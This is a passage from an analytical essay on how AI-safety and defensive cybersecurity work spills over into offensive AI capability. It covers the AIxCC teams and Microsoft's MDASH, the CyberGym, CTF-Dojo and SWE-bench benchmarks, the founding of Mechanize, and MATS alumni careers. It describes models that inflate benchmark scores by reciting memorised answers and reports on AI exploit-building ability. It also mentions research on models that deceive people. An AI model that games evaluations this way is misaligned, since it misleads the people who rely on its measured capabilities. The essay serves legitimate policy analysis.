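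Neither Kim nor Microsoft says how much this help improved the model. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) dates the first use of the training data to March 2026, about two months after Kim arrived, which is consistent with such help. According to the summary, Microsoft began with a general coding model and added tasks in finding, triggering and repairing flaws. The summary names no data from AIxCC. The evidence therefore supports a contribution by people who had taken part in the competition, but doesn't show whether any of the competition's data went into the model.

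The model has some offensive ability, but it looks limited. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports a score of zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of building working attacks. The model scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether an AI system can exploit real flaws in web applications. It also scored 0.651 on CRSBench, the benchmark partly drawn from the AIxCC final. Microsoft lets only approved MDASH customers use the model, and only inside MDASH.

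### Attackers, defenders or both

So far, the work at Microsoft appears to have helped defenders much more than attackers. Microsoft can fix the flaws it finds in Windows and send the fixes to its customers. Attackers can't use MDASH to search for the same flaws unless they get past the approval process or steal the system. Kim thinks that scanning software before its release could let defenders win for the first time in his career.

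Attackers get some benefit from this work. Microsoft has published a detailed account of MDASH's design, which other groups can imitate. Attackers can also compare a program before and after a security update, work out what flaw was fixed and attack customers who have not installed the update. This is true however the flaw was found, but repairing flaws faster means more updates for hospitals and small companies to install.

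The largest risk comes from later uses of the research. If Microsoft trained a general coding model in the environments that Kim's group helped to design, many more people, including attackers, could benefit from the result. The data summary describes the opposite flow, from a general coding model to a restricted security model. Under the accounting rule, the relevance to offence (R) is therefore low while access stays restricted. R would rise sharply if FORGE automated attacks and the method became widely available.

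### Would it have happened anyway?

Kim would probably have eventually worked on finding software flaws at a large company even without AIxCC. He says this has been his field throughout his career, and he had already worked at Samsung. Many of his PhD students could also have found jobs in industry. The competition's main effect was probably to give them two years of practice with language models, a public victory and a reason to move as a group. The additional share (A) may be small for the number of people who moved, but it is likely to be larger for their skills and for how quickly they built MDASH.

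The contest also seems to have diverted few people from frontier labs, because Team Atlanta drew on universities and Samsung, and few of its members would otherwise have spent those two years at such a lab. Their later move to Microsoft might have kept them from joining another AI company. Whether that helped or hurt attackers would depend on which company it was and how strictly it controlled its models.

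Microsoft might have built a similar scanner without them. It already had teams of experts looking for flaws in Windows, and Google had the same idea, as its trial system shows. But Kim says his group had a system ready for use only six months after choosing a project. That would probably have taken longer without people who had just done something similar.

Much of the success is due to the general models. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* reports how ordinary coding agents performed in 2026 on 51 flaws from the AIxCC final. The agents had simple instructions and none of the finalists' special methods. The table compares them with the finalists and with the fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran.

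| System | Found | Found and fixed | Language-model cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven finalists together, 2025 | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) | not comparable |
| Ordinary fuzzer | 34 of 63 (54%) | does not fix flaws | none |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 47 of 51 (92%) | 42 of 51 (82%) | $9.52 |
| Opencode with GLM-5.1 | 43 of 51 (84%) | 35 of 51 (69%) | $1.73 |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 23 of 51 (45%) | 16 of 51 (31%) | $0.91 |

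The newer agents had advantages in this comparison. Each had three attempts at every task, whereas the finalists' systems had to handle dozens of projects at once with nobody to restart them. The organisers had also published the challenges by then, so some models may have seen the flaws or the patches during training. Still, the two rows for Claude Code show results for the same software and instructions with different models, and the stronger model found twice as many flaws.

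Microsoft draws a different lesson from MDASH, arguing that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input." The harness is the software that gives the models their tasks and tools. Microsoft's evidence includes MDASH's score of 88% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws. That was about five points above the next entry, even though MDASH used models that anyone could buy. The lead is useful but much smaller than the difference between the two Claude models. Kim also says that a general agent accounts for more than half of the bugs MDASH finds, although these tend to be the shallower ones. The competition's methods may therefore matter most for flaws that a general agent misses.

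Microsoft still relies on another lab's general model too. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) say in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that Microsoft's model can handle up to 90% of the tasks and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 takes the hardest ones.

The competition's counterfactual effect through the tooling channel is therefore fading quickly. In August 2025, Atlantis could have given a capable attacker something that was hard to get elsewhere. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 six months later, and an attacker with access to it could get similar results by giving a coding agent simple instructions. Anthropic may refuse such requests or close the attacker's account, but Atlantis also relies on commercial models, so its users face the same obstacle. They can avoid it by connecting OSS-CRS to a model on their own machines, if they have one that is good enough.

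### A different licence or a slower release

A licence that banned attacks would have done little good. The Open Source Initiative approves only licences that allow every kind of use, so DARPA would have had to drop its requirement for an approved licence. Criminals would have ignored the ban, but honest companies would have followed it, including those that test their clients' systems by attacking them with permission.

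A staged release would have been more practical. DARPA could have given the systems to maintainers and approved researchers first, then to everyone after six months or a year. OpenSSF similarly restricts access to CRSBench, whose users have to request the data and accept an agreement. Chin and colleagues also gave users at least 30 days to install each patch before describing the flaw it fixed.

A six-month delay in releasing the code would have kept it from attackers while it was furthest ahead of general coding agents. But most of the systems were hard for outsiders to run during those months, so the delay would mainly have stopped highly skilled groups from using them. Those groups were also the most capable of building something similar.

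Maintainers might have lost less from a delay than the published totals suggest. FuzzingBrain, Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug would have kept their own systems and could still have found most of the flaws that Woeste lists. Independent researchers and smaller projects would have lost more. OSS-CRS can work with more than 1,000 projects that already use Google's free fuzzing service. If each had to apply for access, and each application took a maintainer and a reviewer an hour apiece, the total would be over 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. DARPA could easily have paid the reviewers, but many maintainers are volunteers.

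Another option would have been to publish the repair tools and restrict the tools that find flaws. Many maintainers need help repairing flaws more urgently than help finding them. Chin and colleagues report that curl ended its rewards for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, and that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, criticised Google for reporting flaws without supplying patches. In August 2025 the two kinds of tool were hard to separate because each finalist had built a single connected system, but OSS-CRS now makes it possible. Repairs are also cheaper. In OpenSSF's tests with Opus 4.6, an attempt to find a flaw cost $10.91 and an attempt to fix one cost $1.19. But maintainers who had only the repair tools would have to wait for somebody else to report each flaw, and an attacker might find it first.

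## Security datasets and safety tests reused to train models

AI companies can build on the data behind defensive tools as well as the tools themselves. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of old flaws in open-source software, which several AI Cyber Challenge teams used to test their systems. Other researchers have since turned part of the collection into a benchmark for AI models, and companies quote the scores when they promote new models.

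A developer can use a public benchmark to measure a model, to decide what to improve next, or to train a model on the tasks themselves. Measuring doesn't make the model more capable. Spillover occurs if the developer also uses the benchmark to guide improvements or trains on it, and a rising score alone isn't enough to establish whether that happened.

A model's score can rise without any change to the model. SWE-bench tests models on repairing faults in real Python programs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks, but 33.2% of a smaller set from which reviewers had removed faulty tasks. On another short version, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software that supplied its instructions and tools.

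Measuring a model, directing a developer's work and training a model are different uses of a benchmark, and each needs different evidence. A published score, with an account of how the company ran the test, is enough to show that the company used the benchmark for measurement. Showing that it directed a developer's work requires evidence about decisions, such as a plan with a target score or a statement that the developer tuned a model for the test. Training is easiest to establish when developers describe their data and compare the same model with and without it. If they don't, outsiders can check whether a model recites answers that were not in its prompt, or does much better on tasks published before its training data ends than on later ones. Reciting an answer suggests that the model saw it in training, but not that anyone intended this.

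### From OSS-Fuzz to CyberGym

OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, has run since 2016 and reports crashes to the maintainers. Mei and colleagues say it had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2025, while Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report over 13,000 in *CyberGym*.

OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that caused each crash, but that input is of little use to researchers if the old version of the program no longer builds. Programs depend on other software, which changes or disappears over time. In a comparison by Mei and colleagues, existing methods failed to build 63% of the old versions. Their own method, ARVO, automates the rebuilding and succeeded with 6,138 flaws in 311 projects, or 81% of the flaws they attempted. For each flaw, anyone can download working copies of the program from before and after the repair.

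An earlier group spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws by hand, or about ten hours each. At that rate, reproducing the 6,138 flaws in ARVO would take one person about 60,000 hours, or 30 years of work. A university group probably couldn't afford that, but a frontier lab could, so ARVO would save the lab only money and some months. Mei and colleagues suggest using ARVO's pairs of flaws and repairs to train machine-learning models.

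The CyberGym benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, and 1,368 of the flaws (91%) come from ARVO. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created CyberGym, partly with money from the US National Science Foundation. In the main task, a model receives a program's code and a short description of a known flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one.

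Wang and colleagues tested eleven models, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full benchmark, at 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length before acting. The table shows how far scores have risen since. The later Claude figures come from *CyberGym*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results, and the GPT figures come from The Decoder, a technology news site.

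| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |

Some of the rise from 18% to 86% may come from differences in test conditions. Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt after 100 steps, and companies may have allowed their own models more steps. But the companies' conditions would have to be very generous to explain most of the rise.

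OpenAI used a CyberGym score to promote GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model for approved users, in June 2026, and Microsoft did the same for MDASH. Wang and colleagues note that the benchmark also appears in the system cards (developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks) of Claude and two Chinese model families, Kimi and GLM. These examples show that developers measure their models with CyberGym. Companies that advertise a score also have a reason to raise it, but that isn't evidence that they trained on the tasks.

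Wang and colleagues looked for signs of such training in four early models by comparing flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones, but there were only 142 later tasks, and a gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The check could have detected heavy memorisation but not a small effect. It also won't work for a model whose training data runs past April 2025, because the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from that month.

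As scores approach the maximum, small differences between models become harder to interpret. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills. The Berkeley group has already produced a broader successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which asks models to find, trigger and repair 920 flaws in 139 projects.

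CyberGym's main task also covers only part of what an attacker needs. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by about 4 points on CyberGym but by almost 14 on ExploitGym, where models have to build working attacks. The Cyber model refuses fewer requests, which may account for some of the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly reports that the released version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks, but that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two were too close to the maximum to show it. Training a model on CyberGym might therefore help attackers less than its higher score would suggest.

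### From pwn.college to CTF-Dojo

The evidence of training is much clearer for pwn.college, a platform that Arizona State University developed to teach practical computer security. It keeps an archive of "capture the flag" exercises from past competitions, which players solve by recovering a hidden piece of text. Yan Shoshitaishvili, who helped start the archive, also co-authored ARVO.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues at Amazon's cloud business and Monash University turned 658 capture-the-flag security exercises into training environments. Setting up one exercise can take an expert up to an hour, so doing all 658 by hand might have taken one person four months. The team instead had a language model write the set-up files, which took about half a second per exercise.

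Two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the exercises. In some attempts they received hints from solutions that human players had published, which raised the average number of exercises solved from 168 to 217. The team kept 486 records of successful attempts, covering 274 exercises, and trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model to imitate them.

The team tested the models on 323 exercises from three other collections, after removing three training exercises that overlapped with them. With the training, the smallest model's average success rate rose from 13.3% to 18.9%, the middle one's from 20.1% to 25.7%, and the largest one's from 22.0% to 31.9%. The team tested each model on the same exercises with and without the training, so the training very likely caused the gains. The largest model solved about 32 more exercises, half of them from a collection for high-school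 students. On the professional-level collection, it solved 7 of 40 exercises, up from 2.

DeepSeek-V3, which anyone could already download, scored 30.3% on the same tests without this training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 39.0%. Attackers therefore gained little they couldn't already get, except that the trained Qwen3 models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and so cheaper to run. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes it easier to train powerful security agents, which others could misuse, but they decided to release the code.

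The same capability was available without pwn.college. In an earlier project, Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and others trained the same three Qwen3 models on 9,464 synthetic records that a language model had generated without running any exercises. The largest model reached 33.4%, slightly better than its CTF-Dojo counterpart. Training on the pwn.college archive achieved nearly as much with about a twentieth of the data. At least four other public archives existed, but the team found most of them poorly maintained, inconsistent or too narrow. In the accounting rule, the additional share (A) is therefore close to zero for what the models could do, and higher for the reduction in training data.

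All these were research models built on Qwen3, so the results don't show whether Amazon used the exercises for the models it sells.

### From a danger test to a coding target

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities. The ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the Medium level in the framework's "Model Autonomy" risk category. The academic researchers who created SWE-bench describe the new version as part of a collaboration with OpenAI's Preparedness team in their project notes, which OpenLM reproduces.

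OpenAI improved a popular existing test, SWE-bench, which came out in 2023 with tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. They rejected 68.3%, often because the description was too vague or the automatic checks would fail correct answers, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. OpenAI said it was worried that the original test made models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were.

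The improvements that made SWE-bench Verified a better safety warning also made it a better target for anyone selling a coding model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how developers came to report their scores routinely when launching frontier models. By early 2026, the best score was 80.9%.

There is some direct evidence that SWE-bench guided developers' work. Wang and colleagues describe three open models, SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B, as specialised for solving it. All three did well on SWE-bench, but none solved more than 2% of CyberGym's tasks. At least at that size, tuning a model to repair ordinary faults did very little to help it trigger security flaws. Much larger general models have improved at both, so this result may not hold for a frontier lab that trains on coding tasks of every kind.

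In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID number.

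This shows that the models had seen some of the answers in training, probably unintentionally, because the tasks come from public code that many developers use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score had risen by 6 percentage points in the previous six months, so remembered answers could account for a rise of that size. They may not explain all of it, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

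OpenAI competes on these scores, so it had an interest in dismissing a test on which progress had slowed. But Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Accidental training of this kind adds almost nothing to the spillover. A remembered answer raises the score without making the model much better at new problems, so its relevance to offence (R) is close to zero. The value of A is also close to zero, because developers would have trained on the same public code if OpenAI had never released its version. Any spillover from SWE-bench Verified more likely came from giving developers an accurate, automatically scored target. Even that could only have had a limited effect, since coding models were already valuable products and the original benchmark was already popular. Measuring it would require knowing what the labs planned to work on before and after August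 2024.

### Reasons to publish

Publishing a dataset lets outsiders find its mistakes. When Mei and colleagues rebuilt the programs in OSS-Fuzz's records, they found errors in 1,518 of 10,440 entries. More than 300 flaws were still present in current software although OSS-Fuzz had marked them as fixed, so the maintainers would have had no reason to keep working on them. Google is now adopting their system, ARVO, as the part of OSS-Fuzz that reproduces flaws.

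Defenders can also use a benchmark to find new flaws. While testing models on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues noticed that some inputs also crashed the repaired programs. They investigated and found 18 incomplete repairs and 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects and found another 25. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed 10 of the 34. To limit the risk, the team only included flaws in CyberGym that maintainers had repaired at least three months earlier. This gives users time to install the repair, but it doesn't stop a developer from training on the data.

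Independent testers can also check companies' claims. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra advertises a score of 100% on a security test called ExploitBench (OpenAI, September 2026). On CyberBench, which uses crashes like those in OSS-Fuzz, the evaluation company Vals AI gives Astra 41% and GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, 68%. The tests are different, and Astra may have refused some of the tasks, so the lower score doesn't mean that it is worse at security work. But someone who read only the launch page wouldn't know about the CyberBench result.

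### Hidden tests, marker strings and access on request

A hidden test has private tasks or scoring, so developers can't easily train on them. Part of SWE-bench Multimodal, a version of SWE-bench that includes images, has been hidden in this way since January 2025. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, has 1,865 tasks split into a public set, a held-out set and a set from commercial code, according to the technology journalist Sawers.

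OpenAI found fewer and milder signs that models had memorized answers to SWE-bench Pro than to SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But OpenAI was reporting scores from Pro's public set, so hiding tasks may not explain the difference. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Outsiders would have more trouble finding such faults in a hidden set because they couldn't read the tasks.

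BB Arena, a commercial site, tests models on 100 private security exercises. In its *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, the best model solves only 22. The low score is consistent with models never having seen the exercises, but it could also reflect their difficulty, since models get no source code and have to complete four stages. The site's operator also offers exercises for training AI, so buyers of its training data have to trust it to keep the two collections separate.

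Organisers can get a similar benefit by adding new tasks after a model's training data ends. CyberGym's 139 most recent flaws served this purpose for the early models. But someone has to keep finding new tasks, although ARVO updates automatically and could supply many of them.

A marker string, or canary, is a distinctive run of characters that a test's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by marker strings, and password protection for published tests, but does not measure how much either helps. For benchmarks like CyberGym and SWE-bench Verified, the repairs also exist in the original projects' public code, which has no marker, so a developer could remove every copy of the benchmark and still train on the answers. Markers also depend on developers' cooperation. One would not have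 stopped Zhuo and colleagues, who chose pwn.college's exercises because they wanted training data.

If a dataset were available only on request, its owner could check who is asking and make them agree not to train on it, much as OpenSSF requires an agreement from CRSBench's users. There is some evidence that careful companies follow such terms. Zhuo and colleagues used no OpenAI or Anthropic models to produce their training records, because those companies restrict such use. They used open models instead and still got their result. If pwn.college had banned training, the team might similarly have turned to another archive or gone back to synthetic records. Meanwhile, students in the 145 countries where people use the platform might have had to apply for exercises they can now open without asking.

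## Epoch AI, Mechanize and the careers of people trained with safety money

The owner of a dataset can ask users to agree not to train models on it, but it is much harder to attach conditions to what an employee has learned. This difficulty led to a public quarrel in April 2025, when three people from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched Mechanize, a company to build training environments for AI models. The founders' long-term aim is to automate every kind of job.

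Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, identifies the three as Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022 and helped lead it from the start. Barnett had already left Epoch when they announced the company, and the other two planned to stay for about another month.

### What Epoch paid for

Most of Epoch's money came from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), a large American grant-maker whose causes include work on the risks of AI. Epoch AI's *Our funding*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, shows that Coefficient gave $13.3 million between June 2022 and March 2025, about 90% of the total. It gave another $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched. Nearly all of this was general support, which Epoch could spend as it thought best.

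Whether Epoch AI was a defensive project is debatable. Its main funder supported it because of AI risk, but Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and acknowledges that many of its projects may help to advance AI. Epoch chooses projects for what they teach the public about AI.

Barnett said in 2025 that Mechanize was funded separately from Epoch and didn't plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. A critic replied that the word "meaningful" left him a lot of leeway, but offered no evidence that he was wrong. Tools therefore look like a minor route in this case.

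The founders' skills probably mattered more. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot of another benchmark in 2024. People who build such tests have to find tasks that current models fail and write programs that mark the answers reliably, and so do people who build training environments. Epoch's list of projects doesn't show who worked on which, so it is unclear how much of this each founder learned there. But all three had spent years studying what models could do and how fast they were improving, and had become well known for it. That must have helped them to raise money and win customers.

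### What Mechanize sold

Mechanize says it sells its environments to the leading AI labs and doesn't train models itself. The company is starting with software engineering, so a typical task is to add a feature to a program or find the cause of a bug.

A supporter of Mechanize has claimed online that the company mostly sells coding environments to Anthropic. Independent evidence is indirect. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investment firm's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, apparently more than any other lab. That makes the claim plausible, but the estimate covers many suppliers and doesn't give Mechanize's share.

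The company's connection to Google is clearer. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), drawing on Business Insider reporting, described talks in August 2026 about a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of the staff to evaluate and develop its models and license the company's technology non-exclusively, so other labs could still use it. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, puts the staff at about 35, which makes the price roughly $43 million per employee. Earlier in the year, investors had valued the whole company at $500 million.

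Google completed the hiring deal in September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which also cites Business Insider. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Google DeepMind since August. The $1.5 billion figure dates from the negotiations, so the final price may differ.

A frontier lab was therefore willing to pay a great deal for these people's skills, but the price doesn't show how much of those skills they owed to Epoch, or how much the labs would have lacked without them. Other companies sell similar products, such as the coding environments with automatic marking in Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, and the labs could also have built more of their own.

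The net effect depends heavily on what people would have done otherwise, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that Mechanize's three founders would have worked on general AI models if Epoch had never existed. Epoch then kept each of them from that work for about three years, or at most nine person-years in total. At its size in August 2026, Mechanize did that much work in about three months. But most of its staff would presumably have found other jobs in the industry. If a tenth of the company's work would not have happened otherwise, Mechanize would take more than two and a half years to offset the nine person-years.

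It is even less certain whether this work helps offence. Tuning small models for SWE-bench did little to help them trigger security flaws, but a frontier lab's training is much broader. Neither Mechanize nor its customers have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without Mechanize's environments.

### Betrayal or a change of job

Dyos reports that Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Another critic thought the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to the labs' capabilities work all along.

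The more careful critics argued that even if the founders broke no agreement, they damaged the trust that other forecasters depended on. In their view, a forecasting group needs staff with a range of opinions, because a group that agrees about everything will miss its own mistakes. It also needs outsiders to share what they know. If employees use what they hear to start a company that speeds up AI, outsiders will talk less freely and funders will avoid groups with mixed views.

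Others asked whether Epoch owed its donors anything. In early 2023 it was raising money to cover its work until September 2025. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, has said that he started the group to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that he grew more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. By 2025 he personally favoured faster development. A donor who gave in 2023 might not have given to the same people two years later. One commenter suggested that an organisation whose views change this much may have a duty to offer to return unspent money. But the donors had paid for data and forecasts, and Epoch was still producing them.

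Barnett said in his defence that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down, and that as far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary had no such condition. He thought it absurd to expect an employee to stay loyal forever to the opinions of a former employer's funders. His supporters added that the founders had hidden nothing, since they had dismissed the usual arguments about AI risk in long public interviews before they started the company.

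One critic answered part of this by comparing the founders to a lawyer who spends several years at an environmental charity, gains skills and a reputation, and then takes a well-paid job with a timber company. Most people would think less of that lawyer even if the charity's contract allowed the move. The comparison works best if the charity openly took one side of a dispute, and Epoch's position was much less clear.

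Defenders also pointed out that a rule forbidding people to use what they learned at an organisation against its interests would apply to former OpenAI employees who warn the public about OpenAI. Anyone who admires those employees but condemns the Mechanize founders is objecting to faster AI, and could say so without mentioning loyalty.

A reader can accept most of Barnett's defence and still count Mechanize as a spillover, because the accounting rule is based on what the grants caused, not on whether anyone broke a promise. Epoch's work also helped people who worry about AI. Sevilla notes that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read warnings about rapid AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's research, although he disagrees with both.

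Some critics expected the affair to make it harder for Epoch to raise money. Coefficient has since given it $26.1 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026, which is more than all its grants up to April 2025 combined. Coefficient evidently still thinks the work is worth funding, but the grants don't show how large it believes the spillover was.

### How often trainees end up working on capabilities

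Three people are too few to show what usually happens to those trained with safety money. Training programmes have tracked their former participants, and the most useful figures come from MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced AI safety researchers for about ten weeks.

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, and 46% replied. Of those, 78% said they were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. Just over 1% said they were working on AI capabilities.

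The next year, MATS used LinkedIn profiles and personal websites instead of asking alumni about their work. It found 242 of the 292 people who had finished the programme before 2025. About 80% were working on AI safety and about 10% on capabilities. MATS estimated that only about six alumni were doing capability work at a frontier lab.

The second result is more reliable because it covers 83% of the alumni and doesn't depend on who chose to respond. It still leaves out 50 people, so the true share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them worked on capabilities, to 25%, if all of them did.

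The difference between 1% and 10% may partly reflect job changes, and the two counts cover different rounds of the programme. A gap like this could also arise if people who had left the field were less likely to answer a safety programme's questionnaire. If a tenth of those who did not answer the first survey were working on capabilities, the share for the whole group would have been about 6%.

The figures for safety work at the labs are less exact. Among the alumni who worked on safety, 27% were at for-profit organisations, a category that includes both frontier labs and small safety companies. So at most about 22% of all alumni were doing safety work at a frontier lab. ARENA, a London course of about a month that teaches programming skills for alignment research, has mainly published end-of-course surveys, which are better evidence of what participants learned and planned to do than of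 where they worked several years later.

All these numbers depend on somebody's judgement of what counts as safety work. A researcher who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably could reasonably describe the work as alignment or as product improvement. Programmes have an interest in counting jobs as safety work, since they use the results to apply for their next grant, and people who still hope to work in the field have a reason to describe their own jobs that way. Job titles don't settle the matter, because labs often keep project details secret.

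### Why a job at a lab is not enough

Suppose a former trainee joins a frontier lab and teaches its models to refuse to help with attacks. The lab has gained an employee trained with safety money, but attackers are worse off. The result could be different if her work removed the last obstacle to selling a much more capable model, as Habryka thought RLHF had done. Some critics of the labs go further and argue that most safety research inside them ends up excusing or assisting the race to build larger models.

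A lab with hundreds of good applicants could also have filled her post without her. Some trainees would have gone into capability work if there had been no programme, and the programme may have led a few of them to choose other work. MATS could learn something about this by following the applicants it only just turned down. If, for example, 15% of them later worked on capabilities, compared with 10% of the people it accepted, the programme would seem to have kept people away from that work, provided the two groups were similar to begin with.

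A count of frontier lab employees can also miss the most important cases. In 2025 it would have missed the founders of Mechanize, who worked at a small company that sold to those labs but trained no models itself. Besiroglu would have entered the count only in August 2026.

Averages are a poor guide for a similar reason. Most of Ngo's examples of safety researchers who advanced the frontier involve a handful of people, such as Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving. If one trainee in a hundred starts a company that every lab wants to buy from, that person could matter more than all the other capability workers in the group combined. A programme with 300 alumni would have about three such people, too few to estimate the rate with confidence.

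### From the labs to defence

People also leave frontier labs for defensive work. After Paul Christiano left OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, and its testing team later became METR, which measures how capable and dangerous new models are. Irving left DeepMind and in 2024 joined the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to lead its research. Both had helped to make language models more useful, and they took that experience to organisations that check the labs' work.

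Security start-ups also attract people from the labs. Newcomer's *Venture Investors See Big Promise in AI-Native Cybersecurity Startups* mentions RunSybil, whose co-founders came from OpenAI and Meta. The company does penetration testing, which means attacking clients' systems with their permission. Under the accounting rule, each such move adds to displacement (D) if the founders would otherwise have kept improving general models.

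The size of that displacement is hard to judge from a founder's last employer, because someone who protected a lab's own network was not building models, and their departure would hardly slow the lab's research. Not every defensive company recruits from the labs. Newcomer describes another start-up, Cylake, whose founder had earlier founded the established security firm Palo Alto Networks. Penetration testing is also close to offence, and if a lab later bought a company like RunSybil, the company's staff would bring back better attack skills than they had left with. Team Atlanta's move to Microsoft shows how quickly a successful defensive team can join a large AI company.

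No one seems to have published a count of moves in this direction that could be compared with the MATS figures. A fair comparison would follow everyone who left a frontier lab in a given year, just as MATS followed everyone who finished its programme. Without that data, a few well-known cases on each side show only that people move both ways.

### Hiring people who agree

After Mechanize launched, some critics proposed that safety organisations look more carefully at the values of the people they hire. An Epoch employee answered that this would create an intellectual bubble. The objection is strongest for forecasting, where someone who doubts that AI is dangerous may notice errors that others miss. It is weaker for a small team that designs safeguards and handles sensitive information.

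Screening would also miss people who later change their minds. Sevilla's views shifted while he was running the organisation, partly because of what he learned there. Applicants who want the job can find out which answers the interviewers prefer. Screening may cause legal trouble too, at least in Britain, where equality law protects some philosophical beliefs. A tribunal ruled in 2009 that a belief about climate change could be one of them, but it is unclear whether a court would treat opinions about AI risk the same way.

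One commenter thought Epoch's mistake lay more in its choice of projects, such as tests of how well models use computers, than in its choice of staff. A funder can influence projects more easily than hiring, by paying for particular projects instead of giving general support. It could pay for measurements of chips and spending, for example, but not for new coding tasks. However, the restriction would cover only the funder's own money, and Epoch also does paid work for AI companies. Epoch says it avoids subsidising them by charging at least as much as industry consultants do. A funder that refused to support benchmarks would also lose a way of finding out what the newest models can do.

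### Limits on later jobs

A contract could forbid employees to work on AI capabilities for a year or two after they leave. California, where Mechanize and several of the largest labs are based, voids almost all such contracts, and since 2024 it has done so even if the employee signed in another state. British courts will enforce a restriction only if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and goes no further than necessary. A charity that trains people in AI safety would probably have a harder time in court than a company, because it has no customers to lose to a rival in the sense that a company does.

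Governments limit what their former staff can do, which one critic of the founders cited as a precedent. American law stops many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year or more. It generally leaves them free to work in the same industry, so a ban on all capability work would be much broader. It would also be harder to define. Such a ban might prevent a trainee from joining Anthropic to study how its models deceive people, if the same team also made those models more useful.

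A one-year limit could have delayed Mechanize until the middle of 2026, but this might not have achieved much, because the labs would have had other suppliers in the meantime. Good applicants unwilling to give up a year of their careers could also have gone straight to a lab, and the safety organisation would have lost the work they might have done first.

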